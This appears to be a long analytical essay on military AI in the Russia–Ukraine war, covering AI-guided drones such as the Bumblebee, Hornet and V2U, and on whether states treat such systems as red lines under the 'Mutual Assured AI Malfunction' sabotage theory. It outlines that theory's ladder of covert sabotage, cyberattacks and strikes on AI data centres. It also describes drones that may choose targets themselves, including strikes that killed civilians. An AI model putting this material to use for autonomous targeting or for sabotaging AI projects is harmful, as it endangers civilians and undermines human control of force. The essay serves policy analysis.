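# Battlefield AI in Ukraine and Gaza, and where states draw red lines

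## What it would mean for states to tolerate military AI

Armies now use artificial intelligence (AI) in combat, chiefly to guide weapons and find targets. In the war between Russia and Ukraine, drones fly roughly 80 percent of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a mid-2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Software that recognises targets and helps drones navigate is routine there. Journalists have reported that Israel's army used software in Gaza to suggest people and buildings to attack. Critics have objected to both uses, but no great power is known to have threatened or attacked a rival to stop such a system.

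That absence appears to conflict with a 2025 theory that rival powers will sabotage any AI project that threatens to give one state dominance. Either the weapons now in use fall outside the theory's scope, or states have not behaved as it predicts. Deciding between these explanations requires some definitions, a close look at the theory, and a way to tell when a state has actually tolerated something.

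### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Governments have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Most writers borrow the Pentagon's definition from Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023. Under that directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can pick out and attack targets by itself after somebody has switched it on. The definition depends on what the person does, not on how sophisticated the machine is.

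An old and fairly simple weapon can qualify as autonomous. From the early 1990s, Israel's Harpy drone could detect an enemy radar transmitter and destroy it without anyone choosing that particular radar. The example comes from *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul, They Need an Update*, a 2026 article on Just Security, a website about law and national security. Similarly, once someone switches on a spam filter that deletes messages unread, the software picks which messages to delete.

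Terminal guidance, a more modest capability, is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target, usually one that a person has chosen. For example, a pilot marks a truck on the drone's camera feed, and the software keeps the drone pointed at the truck even if jamming cuts the radio link. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American drone that dives into its target and explodes, worked this way, with pilots giving up control only for the final dive.

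The Pentagon classes such weapons as semi-autonomous because a person selected the target. The original 2012 text of the directive said that a drone that lost contact with its operator must not choose targets that no authorised person had already selected. By that test, a drone that loses its link and carries on towards the marked truck is using terminal guidance, but one that starts looking for another truck has become an autonomous weapon.

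A targeting-support system proposes people or places to attack before any weapon moves, and leaves the formal decision to a person. Some analysts want to classify these systems as weapons too. CSIS argues that the Pentagon's definition should include software that assigns targets and determines when to strike, because the lethal decision is moving from the aircraft or missile to that software.

The boundaries between these categories are unclear. Under the Pentagon's rules, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group", such as one particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear under the rules whether the drones may then hunt the tanks one at a time.

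Whether a weapon is autonomous can depend as much on policy as on engineering. Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, can recognise and track targets and coordinate with one another. According to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator must still make the final decision on each attack. The same aircraft could therefore be autonomous in one army and semi-autonomous in another, depending on a software setting and a standing order.

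A rival watching from outside would struggle to tell whether a weapon was autonomous. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) describe how inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical. They find no comparable test for AI systems. A government that threatened to retaliate against "autonomous weapons" as such would therefore have trouble proving that anyone had used one.

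### The theory that rivals will sabotage AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) named the sabotage theory Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither superpower dared to attack because the other could still destroy it in return. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google and now has a drone company that works with Ukraine. Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

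One argument starts from superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state about to build it alone may become able to dictate terms to everyone else, or it may lose control of the system and endanger everyone, including its allies. Either outcome threatens a rival's survival, so the rival has a motive to act before the project succeeds. The motive can exist even if superintelligence is not close. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries, treats the technical possibility of permanent dominance through AI as deeply uncertain but still expects that foreign governments might be extremely concerned about it.

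A motive for sabotage would not deter anybody by itself, so the argument also depends on sabotage being cheap and protection expensive. The largest AI models are trained in data centres that hold tens of thousands of specialised chips, and nobody can currently defend these sites against hypersonic missiles. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that burying such a site would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. A buried site would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Training a model is also an erratic process, so a saboteur's damage can pass for an ordinary failure. A state that understands this should expect to lose its project before completion, and should therefore hesitate to start one.

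Despite the similar name, MAIM works differently from MAD. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) stress that MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on disruption beforehand. They argue that the risk of sabotage therefore deters even if no one can trace the culprit. They compare MAIM to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme.

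Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design the next generation of AI systems with little or no human help. They ask the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if these copies sped up research only tenfold overall, a decade of progress would fit into a year. They think a recursion is the most likely way for a small lead to become one that nobody can close, and the stage at which people would be most likely to lose control.

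The sabotage comes in degrees, and Hendrycks and colleagues arrange them as a ladder:

1. Espionage comes first: reading developers' messages, hacking their phones, learning what to hit.
2. Covert sabotage follows, in which attackers steal a model, quietly spoil its training or make chips fail more often than they should.
3. Overt cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them are visible, and the victim is supposed to notice.
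4. Physical strikes on the same sites are the next rung, though the paper calls these "likely unnecessary".
5. Broader hostilities stand at the top, with attacks on many data centres at once or threats against things that have nothing to do with AI.

They want rival powers to know the ladder in advance, so that nobody mistakes a hacked cooling system for the opening of a war.

The paper is unclear about how far all this describes the present. In the abstract, the three write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" among AI superpowers. In an appendix, where they deny advocating attacks on other countries' facilities, they call it a dynamic that "may soon exist". The difference matters for testing the theory against events, because only the first claim implies anything about how states would have behaved in 2025 and 2026. Critics also doubt that the threat would work and complain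 that its red lines are vague. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) lists several of these critics.

### Where battlefield AI fits

Hendrycks and colleagues touch on military AI in several places, and the places do not fit together well.

They recognise that a policy of sabotage needs a boundary, or states might attack any data centre that worried them. So they propose that rivals use inspections and other transparency measures to distinguish destabilising AI projects from acceptable use. The only acceptable use they name is data centres that "merely run consumer-facing AI services", and they do not mention weapons in either category.

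Their chapter on competitiveness describes drones as cheap, lethal and indispensable, and warns that a state that depends on Chinese manufacturers for key parts could lose its supply when it most needs it. They consider large-scale drone production a near-inevitable step for any state that wants to defend itself. They also urge states to bring AI into command and control, the systems officers use to gather information and issue orders. Because drones could accidentally cross a disputed line, they want governments to keep crisis hotlines open. They also warn that human oversight could decay into a reflexive click of "accept, accept, accept", though they think it may matter less that a person approves every small engagement than that a person approves the severe or escalatory ones. Elsewhere they recommend that superpowers give up trying to be the only state with capable AI and compete in other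 areas, including drone manufacturing, which suggests that they see battlefield AI as an appropriate area for competition.

The passage on superweapons sorts them by how much power they would confer. Some would bring "subnuclear dominance", letting the owner project power widely and subdue its enemies while nuclear deterrence stayed intact. The examples are a cyberweapon that can suddenly wreck a country's infrastructure, exotic electromagnetic pulse devices, and "next-generation drones". Others would bring a "strategic monopoly", upending the nuclear balance and leaving rivals at the owner's mercy. Examples include sensors that reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding and a missile shield that removes an enemy's ability to strike back.

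*Superintelligence Strategy* advises states to build drones but also includes a kind of drone in its list of superweapons. A summary table gives MAIM as the proper response to "destabilizing superweapons." Taken literally, a state could follow the paper's advice on drones until it provoked a maiming attack, and the paper does not say at what point that would happen.

One way to resolve this is to read the theory as aimed at laboratories rather than weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja again list next-generation drones among possible superweapons, but they call any particular weapon less important than the general ability to develop and field breakthroughs faster than anyone else. On this reading, states can tolerate an army with as many drones as it can buy, but should stop a project that could invent ten new kinds of weapon in a year. Most of the text supports this reading, since every rung of the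 ladder except the last concerns data centres, their power supply, their code or their staff.

Alternatively, the difference could be one of degree. A swarm that could destroy an enemy's air force in a night would presumably count as next-generation, while a drone that holds its lock on a truck for the last few hundred metres presumably would not. Most of what armies are now trying to build falls between these two, and the paper gives no number or capability that would separate next-generation systems from the rest.

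What states' lack of response shows depends on how broadly MAIM is read. If it concerns only projects that might lead to superintelligence, it predicts that rivals will leave today's drones alone, and their inaction is not evidence for or against it. Fujimoto and Benz use the theory more broadly, presenting it as a prominent example of "military AI arms control", which they define as diplomatic frameworks that limit dangerous military uses of AI. If the theory covered those uses in general, a long run of unanswered battlefield systems would count against it. The distinction between subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly suggests a narrower possibility that is easier to check. States may tolerate almost anything below the nuclear level and respond only when AI affects the forces that deter nuclear war.

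### How to tell when a state has tolerated something

Here, a state tolerates another state's military AI system if it could make a deterrent response but does not. A deterrent response is a threat or act meant to stop another state from building or using an AI system because of what that system can do. A government can tolerate a weapon without approving of it, even while condemning it every year at the United Nations. A government with no means of responding does not count as tolerating the weapon, because it has no choice.

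A red line is a point beyond which a state has said, or shown by its conduct, that it will retaliate or intervene. For AI, most of the evidence has to come from conduct, because official statements are scarce. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts the lack of a national AI deterrence strategy as a significant gap in American policy. That gap concerns threats against people who steal or sabotage American AI, whereas under MAIM the threat is to sabotage a rival's AI. It is closer to a 2022 proposal by Baum and colleagues, summarised in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), that AI powers could coexist if each credibly threatened to punish attacks on its AI infrastructure.

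When states do respond, their responses range from a statement to a war, and a five-step scale makes them comparable. The scale is coarser than the MAIM ladder for violent responses and finer for peaceful ones, which make up most of the cases.

| Step | What a state does | Nearest rung on the MAIM ladder |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Protest | Condemns the system, in public or in private | None |
| 2. Legal or diplomatic action | Goes to court, proposes a treaty, downgrades relations | None |
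| 3. Denial of parts or services | Blocks the supply of chips, components, software or data | None |
| 4. Sabotage or attack on the project | Hacks, corrupts or bombs what the system depends on | Covert sabotage, overt cyberattack, physical strikes |
| 5. Wider hostilities | Attacks or threatens targets unrelated to the system | Broader hostilities |

A state that only protests or proposes a treaty may still be tolerating military AI. From the third step of the scale upwards, a state is imposing a penalty, and its response counts as deterrent if the AI was the reason for it. A serious threat to take one of these steps also counts, even if the state doesn't carry it out. The scale leaves out espionage, the lowest rung of the MAIM ladder, because spying isn't a useful sign that anyone has crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja note that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology even when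 little is at stake.

The fourth step can miss covert sabotage, which works best when the victim blames bad luck. An absence of known sabotage is therefore weaker evidence of tolerance than an absence of known air strikes. Any finding of tolerance is provisional for that reason.

Four questions apply to each system: who objected, who could have acted, what they did and where that falls on the scale, and whether AI was the reason. Governments, UN officials, campaigners and a company's own staff may all object, but only a government's objection bears directly on a red line. The party that could have acted is often a supplier, because a country that makes the chips or motors has leverage over a drone programme even if its army could never reach it.

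The last of these questions is the hardest to answer and the easiest to skip. Armies at war bomb each other's workshops, and their allies cut off the other side's supplies, whether or not the products contain any AI. An air raid on a factory that makes self-guiding drones is ordinary warfare if the attacker would have bombed the same factory for making drones that pilots steer all the way to the target. Such a raid looks like a step-four event, but it is no evidence of where that state draws a line on AI.

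## Ukrainian drones that complete an attack by themselves

In 2025 a Ukrainian surveillance drone spotted signs that a Russian drone team had moved into abandoned warehouses at Borysivka, an occupied village on the Russian border. A pilot attacked twice with ordinary exploding drones, but Russian jamming stopped both. Two other soldiers, a pilot known as Lipa and a navigator known as Bober, then hit the building with a Bumblebee, a small four-rotor drone whose software can finish an attack after the radio link is lost. *The Dawn of the A.I. Drone* (New York Times, 2025) describes which parts of the attack people carried out and which parts the software did.

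### One attack, step by step

People had narrowed the search before the launch, so Lipa already knew which buildings to look at. He flew the Bumblebee there over the internet, which allows a pilot to sit far behind the front. The New York Times reported that in a demonstration that summer, a crew hit a Russian army van from about 300 miles away.

The next function is automatic target recognition, which *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (CSIS, 2025) divides into three tasks. The software detects objects that might matter in sensor images, classifies them as trucks or people, for example, and tracks them as they move. Pilots of the Bumblebee see a bright green square appear around soldiers, bunkers, vehicles and other drones, often before they have noticed the object themselves. A square means only that the object resembles images the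 software learned from, so it doesn't show who is inside a bunker.

At Borysivka, a person chose the target. One of the drone's cameras showed the eastern side of a building. Bober compared the picture with a digital map and agreed that it was the right building. Lipa flipped a switch, and from then on the software flew the drone.

The Bumblebee's link to its pilot failed during the dive. A jammer broadcasts strong radio noise on the frequencies a drone uses, so the pilot loses the video and the drone loses its steering commands. An ordinary drone usually crashes at that point. The Bumblebee's software kept tracking the building, corrected the drone's heading and speed, and flew it into an outer wall, where it exploded. It was unclear whether any Russian soldiers were hurt. The software relied only on the building's appearance. The belief that a drone team was inside came from earlier surveillance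 and two soldiers with a map.

Terminal guidance, the software that steers this last stretch, beats some jammers because it can take over outside their range. CSIS describes two kinds of Russian jamming. Portable jammers protect a valuable vehicle or position within about 200 to 300 metres, and they used to cut drones off from their pilots just as they arrived. If the software locks on from a kilometre away, the drone no longer needs its pilot by the time it enters that zone. Terminal guidance helps less against larger jammers, which cover a much wider area, because the pilot still has to get the drone close enough to see a target. VGI-9, a widely used Ukrainian system, has a mode for this that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jamming.

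Engineers on both sides also got around jamming without AI, by running a fibre-optic cable from the drone back to its pilot. The Institute for the Study of War, in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), found that both armies had turned to these drones after running into trouble with machine vision. Terminal guidance therefore spread as one of several ways to get past a jammer, and few of the people who adopted it were looking for a weapon that makes its own decisions.

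### What guidance was worth in 2025

CSIS based its study on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The interviewees put the success rate at around 10 to 20 percent for ordinary attack drones and around 70 to 80 percent for drones with autonomous navigation. With autonomous navigation, crews could often use one or two drones on a target that had previously taken eight or nine.

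These two sets of figures roughly agree. If each drone hits with probability *p*, a crew uses 1/*p* drones per hit on average, which is 6.7 drones at 15 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent. Eight or nine drones per target implies a hit rate of 11 to 13 percent.

The cost of a single target shows why Ukraine wanted the software. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a guidance module that costs about $50 to $100. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the drone itself costs $500:

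| | Drones used | Cost of each | Cost per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided, low estimate | 8 | $500 | $4,000 |
| Unguided, high estimate | 9 | $500 | $4,500 |
| Guided, low estimate | 1 | $550 | $550 |
| Guided, high estimate | 2 | $600 | $1,200 |

Even in the comparison least favourable to guidance, guided drones cost $1,200 against $4,000 for unguided ones, a saving of 70 percent. If two guided drones replace eight unguided ones, the module would save money as long as it cost less than three times as much as the drone.

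The two guided drones would also be more likely to succeed. At 75 percent each, the chance that at least one hits is 94 percent, compared with 73 percent for eight drones at 15 percent each. These figures treat every flight as independent, which overstates the chances of the eight, because a jammer that stops one ordinary drone will probably stop the next, as happened at Borysivka. A pilot flies one drone at a time, and the flight to the target often takes more than 20 minutes, so eight attempts in a row take over two and a half hours.

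The CSIS figures are estimates from people who use or sell the drones, and nobody ran a controlled trial. CSIS describes the gain as three- to fourfold, which fits only if the old success rate was 20 percent; starting from 10 percent, the gain would be seven- or eightfold. A "hit" means that the drone landed within a reasonable radius, so a tank may survive one. Highly skilled pilots already reached 30 to 50 percent without guidance, so the software would help them much less. Technicians in Ukraine's Khartia Brigade, one of the units that fly the Bumblebee, told The New York Times that AI-enhanced weapons tend to be brittle and less accurate than weapons in skilled hands. Guidance may have helped average pilots most, since they can now learn the autonomous functions in a day or less.

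Accounts of the technology's range in 2025 also conflict. CSIS gave an average recognition range of one kilometre in combat and two in ideal conditions. A Ukrainian manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War in June called the technology "raw" and said that it lost moving targets and that the cameras on small attack drones could not recognise targets at 500 metres. That summer, The New York Times watched a test by NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian company whose module can lock on from two kilometres. For half an hour, a drone repeatedly dived at a car that was trying to evade it, and the test pilot pulled the drone away at the last moment each time. The test was easier than combat because the car drove slowly and alone, in daylight and open country.

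CSIS found no full autonomy on the battlefield. Drones handled parts of a mission, but people still made the decision to attack. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, only about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year.

### The Hornet

By the end of 2025, NORDA had supplied more than 50,000 modules to units at the front, and another Ukrainian company, X-Drone, said it had supplied more than 30,000 AI-enhanced weapons. Drones that a pilot controlled throughout the flight were still far more common and caused most of the wounds.

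Small quadcopters received the software on a large scale in 2025, and bigger fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones followed in 2026, according to Axe (2026) in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*. From that spring, the bigger drones attacked Russian supply convoys on roads up to about 150 miles behind the front.

The Hornet, a winged drone that carries explosives and has a range of more than 200 kilometres, is the best documented of these drones. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in the three months before September 2026 (Rozouvan, 2026, *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*). That is about 110 a day. The source also said that most of the strikes used AI guidance and targeting, which would mean more than 5,000 AI-guided strikes in those three months.

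All of this comes from one unnamed source, but other evidence is consistent with it. Ukraine says its AI-assisted strikes rose tenfold in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінює сучасну війну та прискорює роботу дронів* (2026) ("Artificial Intelligence Is Changing Modern War and Speeding Up Drones"). The defence ministry says it aims to put machine vision and AI on every drone at the front, as ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* ("AI Has Begun to Control Drones on the Battlefield") reported in August 2026.

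Perennial Autonomy, an American company founded by Eric Schmidt, makes the Hornet, the Bumblebee and an interceptor drone called Merops. It has also operated as Project Eagle and Swift Beat. Schmidt wrote the MAIM paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, with two co-authors. Ukrainian pilots were testing the Bumblebee in combat by December 2024, before the paper appeared.

Schmidt therefore helped write a theory that lists "next-generation drones" among possible superweapons while his company was supplying AI-guided drones to a country at war with a nuclear power. This suggests that at least one of the theory's three authors saw the drones already in service as ordinary weapons, which fits the reading that MAIM is about laboratories. His company also gives him a commercial interest in that reading, though that doesn't make the theory wrong.

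### What the software decides

Most accounts describe the beginning and end of an attack in the same way, but they differ on the middle, when a person or a machine has to pick the target.

| Stage | What the software does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the area | Holds a course or follows a stored route, if necessary without GPS | Chooses the area and often flies the drone |
| Finding objects | Marks and classifies vehicles, people and buildings | Checks the marks against maps and reconnaissance |
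| Choosing a target | On some drones, by some accounts, picks an object of a type set before launch | Locks on to one object, or sets the type and the area in advance |
| Final approach | Tracks the target and steers | Can adjust or cancel on some drones while the link lasts |

According to The New York Times, Schmidt's engineers have not programmed their weapons, including the Bumblebee, for full autonomy, and a human must designate each target. Schmidt said in 2024 that a weapon that makes the decision on its own "would be terrible".

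It is less clear how much of an attack the Hornet carries out by itself. *Just reaching the front line has become very risky* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports that operators can program it to recognise a common type of Russian van and that it then homes in on one without human help. If that is right, the software picks the individual van after a person has specified the type. In a France 24 story that Modern Ghana reposted as *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*, a researcher said that the exact role of AI in the drone remained unclear. A Russian security source told the state news agency TASS that most Ukrainian drones fly pre-programmed routes while some remain under active control. That describes how the drones navigate, and a drone can follow a stored route without choosing its own target.

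How the weapon should be classified depends on whether its operator chooses a particular van or a type of van. The Pentagon allows a semi-autonomous weapon to attack a "specific target group". One convoy would probably qualify, but every van of a certain model on 150 kilometres of road probably would not.

Some developers want to move the human decision to this earlier point. One, whose remarks to NV Business appeared in the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor, asked people to imagine ten drones with the single task of finding and striking tanks or jamming systems somewhere in an area. The developer argued that this relieves the operator of detailed control but not of responsibility. That may be true legally, but in practice the operator would be responsible for strikes on targets that nobody had looked at.

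Ukrainian reporting in October 2026 went further. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026) ("It Is Already Impossible to Stop the Development") described the Bumblebee as able to work with or without a pilot. This seems to conflict with the pilots' earlier statements that a person must designate the target, though the two may be compatible if "without a pilot" refers only to the flight after lock-on. The headline of a Radio Svoboda report by Kuzakov and Martyshchenko (2026), *Знайшов – уразив* ("Found, Struck"), added that the job now needed no operator. The soldier quoted beneath it made a weaker claim, that the AI sees a target from a kilometre away and puts a little square on it, which still leaves somebody to approve the attack.

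The most extreme claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, who told *New Scientist* in 2026 that Ukraine had tested ten fully autonomous quadcopters near Bakhmut about two years earlier. The drones had no radio link and sent back no video, and he said that everything they saw would be killed. By his account, crews later flew piloted drones over the area and found that the ten had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. Nobody else has confirmed the story, and *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes confirmation from Kyiv as unlikely. If Kokhanovskyy is right, Ukraine used weapons in 2024 that were autonomous by any definition, a year before CSIS found none, but one developer's account given two years later is weak evidence for that.

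Officially, Ukraine has no such weapons in service, but sources differ on what the official rule is. According to Small Wars Journal, Ukraine prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack. Taken literally, that would outlaw terminal guidance, which Ukraine is buying in bulk. *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, a 2026 article in the state-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, says more plausibly that the defence ministry bans fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target in the final stage. That rule would allow a Bumblebee to attack a warehouse its pilot had locked on to, but would not allow a Hornet to pick its own van after losing its link.

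In the spring of 2026, a senior Ukrainian official described independent target selection as something that existed but was not yet in mass use. Kyrylo Budanov, the head of the President's Office and a former head of military intelligence, said in an interview at the Kyiv Security Forum on 23 April that drones able to identify targets and manoeuvre independently had already been developed and now needed scaling up, according to the President of Ukraine's website (*Kyrylo Budanov Discussed Negotiations, Drone Technologies, and the Impact of Ukrainian Strikes*, 2026). A Telegram post quoted in Euromaidan Press' *A surprise for the enemy* (2026) promised that the technology would surprise the enemy very soon, but gave no more detail. In May, Budanov spoke of prototypes to *The Times* of London, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Smart autonomous drones will define future wars* (2026). Ukraine launched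 its 10,000 Hornets that summer.

### Ukraine's defence of its AI

Ukraine's main argument for these drones is that Russia has far more soldiers. Ukrainian commanders told CSIS that their central aim was to replace people in direct combat with machines. Mykhailo Fedorov, then first deputy prime minister, told The New York Times that the country must field AI drones in large numbers quickly or risk defeat. Budanov argued that both armies had reached the limit of existing control methods, and that building more drones of the same kind would not solve the problem.

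The government also promises human control. It has supported UN resolutions that stress the human role in the use of force, and it cites the defence ministry's verification rule. But UNITED24 Media also reported that Ukraine had no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, so the promise depends on military rules that the ministry could change.

Critics dispute the argument for different reasons. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is an illusion, because operators are under constant pressure to defer to a faster machine. He did not conclude that Ukraine should stop, and expects any country fighting for its existence to use whatever it has. Peter Asaro of the Stop Killer Robots campaign calls the autonomous selection of targets a moral line that nobody should cross. Some doubts come from inside Ukraine.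 Robert Brovdi, who commands its drone forces, warned of losing control over military AI in 24 Канал's *Автономність без контролю* (2026) ("Autonomy Without Control"). Nazar Bigun, who co-founded NORDA, told The New York Times, "I think we created the monster."

The survival argument is strongest for terminal guidance, because jamming gives Ukraine a clear reason to use it and a person has already chosen the target. The argument is harder to extend to software that chooses the target itself. A lost radio link explains why a pilot cannot steer the drone, but not why nobody could pick the target before the link was lost. Ukraine would have to argue that targets deep behind the front appear and vanish too quickly for a person to choose them in advance, which may well be true of moving supply vans.

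### What Russia did, and whether AI was the reason

Russian troops jam these drones, shoot at them, hang nets over roads and weld cages on to vehicles. Almost all of these defences began as a response to piloted drones. The jamming came before the AI and was the main reason for adding it.

Attacks on factories raise the same difficulty. Russia has bombed Ukrainian arms plants since 2022, when pilots controlled nearly every attack drone from launch to impact. These attacks would count as deterrence of AI only if Russia spared the makers of piloted drones or said it was attacking because of the software.

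A threat against a foreign manufacturer would need the same test, but an American one is a special case, because an attack on Perennial Autonomy in the United States would risk war with a nuclear power, whatever its drones could do. Russia's decision not to bomb the company is therefore evidence of American deterrence and very little evidence of Russian tolerance of AI. The US government has far more leverage over an American company than Russia does, and it showed no sign of wanting to stop Perennial Autonomy. In July 2026 a Hornet flew in a demonstration at a US Marine Corps exercise in California.

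*Дроны не помогут ВСУ переломить ситуацию на передовой* ("Drones Will Not Help Ukraine's Army Turn the Tide at the Front"; Kazakov, 2026), a report for the Russian state outlet Vesti, quotes Vladimir Putin accusing Kyiv of opening "Pandora's box" by using drones against civilian sites and supply lines. His complaint concerns the targets rather than the drones' autonomy, so it would apply equally to piloted drones that hit the same places.

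Russian specialists did notice the AI. In the spring of 2025 a drone manufacturer near Moscow took apart a Bumblebee recovered near the front and reported that it could fly complex routes in radio silence. Its analyst assumed the design was derived from the small helicopter NASA flew on Mars. A month later the Novorossiya Assistance Coordination Center, an ultranationalist group that equips Russian soldiers, published 49 pages by Aleksandr Lyubimov on the same drone. Lyubimov also suspected an American connection, because he had found a photograph of a broken Bumblebee that someone had pulled from the rubbish at a National Guard site in Michigan. He called the drone a serious threat and expected no effective countermeasure soon.

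Russian analysts had found an AI weapon that they could not jam, and both reports linked it to the United States. This is close to the situation in which a broad version of MAIM would predict a warning or an attack, but the analysts treated the weapon as a technical problem for Russia's own engineers. The reports are weak evidence of state policy because neither the manufacturer nor the ultranationalist group speaks for the Kremlin.

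The response most clearly about the AI was competition, with Russia and Ukraine each reacting to the other. Russia put machine vision on its Lancet-3 drone in 2023, and Fedorov announced in February 2024 that Ukraine would soon have an equivalent. In May 2025 Russian developers began mass-producing the Tyuvik, a light attack drone that homes in on a target its operator has picked. Russia has since fielded drones, including the V2U, that reportedly choose their own targets. On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. LB.ua reported that analysis of the wreckage showed the drone had used an AI system to select the target on its own.

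## Russia's V2U drone and the control of chips and parts

The V2U is the Russian drone most likely to have chosen its own targets in combat. It is a small propeller aircraft that launches from a catapult and dives into its target with a warhead of about three kilograms. Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, first noticed it at a public event in Kazan in September 2024. Russia first used it in combat, as far as is known, in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio specialist who inspects recovered drones and works closely with the army, estimated that Russia was launching 30 to 50 a day by mid-May.

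CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". This finding matters because CSIS had found no full autonomy in its 2025 study of Ukraine's drones, but CSIS presents it as likely, not certain.

### The case that the V2U chooses its targets

Early V2Us carried a modem and a Ukrainian SIM card, which let an operator fly the drone by hand over the mobile phone network. By autumn 2025, Ukrainian specialists were finding V2Us with no modem. Mezha's *Enemy AI drone V2U now able to operate completely without communication* reported that Beskrestnov knew of at least three and said jammers could not stop them because there was "nothing to suppress".

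The V2U's main processor is a Jetson Orin, a small computer module that the American company Nvidia designed for robots and machine vision. According to CSIS, the module reportedly runs YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that locates and labels objects in images. To navigate without satellites, the drone appears to compare its camera feed with stored photographs of the terrain, and a laser sensor measures its height.

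The most striking evidence comes from an attack in May 2025 on Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle, and then dived. Each had different colours on its wings, which he thought helped the drones recognise one another. CSIS adds that the drones had left a planned mission to attack, but it calls the theory about the wings an inference.

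The dates weaken this case, because CSIS says V2Us intercepted as late as June and July 2025 still had modems. A person could therefore have steered some or all of the seven drones at Velykyi Burluk, and the modems could also explain how the drones kept formation. CSIS describes no comparable attack by the later version, which nobody could steer. The best evidence of independent behaviour and the best evidence that no operator was involved therefore come from different versions of the drone.

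A strike on a market also does not show that software chose the target. Long War Journal suggests that the AI may have failed to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or that its developers may have programmed it to attack both, since Ukrainian troops often drive civilian cars. A human pilot could have made the same mistake or hit the market on purpose.

### What wreckage can and cannot prove

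An examiner who finds no modem or antenna can be fairly sure that nobody steered the drone after launch, but can't tell from that whether a person chose its target. *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's Autonomous Long-Range Weapons", 2026), by the Molfar Intelligence Institute, a Ukrainian research group, points out that the American Tomahawk cruise missile could already compare the ground with pictures in its memory in the 1980s. The Tomahawk needed no pilot, but a person had chosen its target before launch. A V2U without a modem could be doing the same thing more cheaply.

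CSIS warns that finding the parts needed for autonomy in a drone doesn't confirm that it operated autonomously. Recovered software is better evidence because it can contain the list of objects the drone would attack, but it is still evidence only of what the drone was able to do. To learn what happened on one flight, an investigator would need the mission file the crew loaded, or a record of what the software detected and when it committed to a target. CSIS cites no such record for the V2U.

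The evidence is fuller for the Molniya drone that hit the Zaporizhzhia petrol station in July 2026. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that Ukrainian experts found the drone was flying in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. Some failed to explode, which left their Jetson Orin modules intact, and the experts could read the data because it was unencrypted. They found terrain images for navigation and code that, they said, showed which kinds of object the drone would recognise and attack.

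The experts believe that the crew sent the drone to a particular petrol station and that the software then looked for propane tanks. According to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), the drone failed to get around a building and exploded nearby without reaching the tanks. Under the definition in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, whether it acted as an autonomous weapon depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, a person selected it and the software only chose where to hit. If it was a tank, the weapon selected it. The V2U's alleged behaviour at Velykyi Burluk would be a clearer case of autonomy, since nobody is said to have sent those drones to the market.

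Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at CSIS, called the Zaporizhzhia attack the first documented case in which a Russian drone using an autonomous system killed civilians. CSIS mentions earlier civilian casualties from the V2U, but no account of the market attack gives a death toll.

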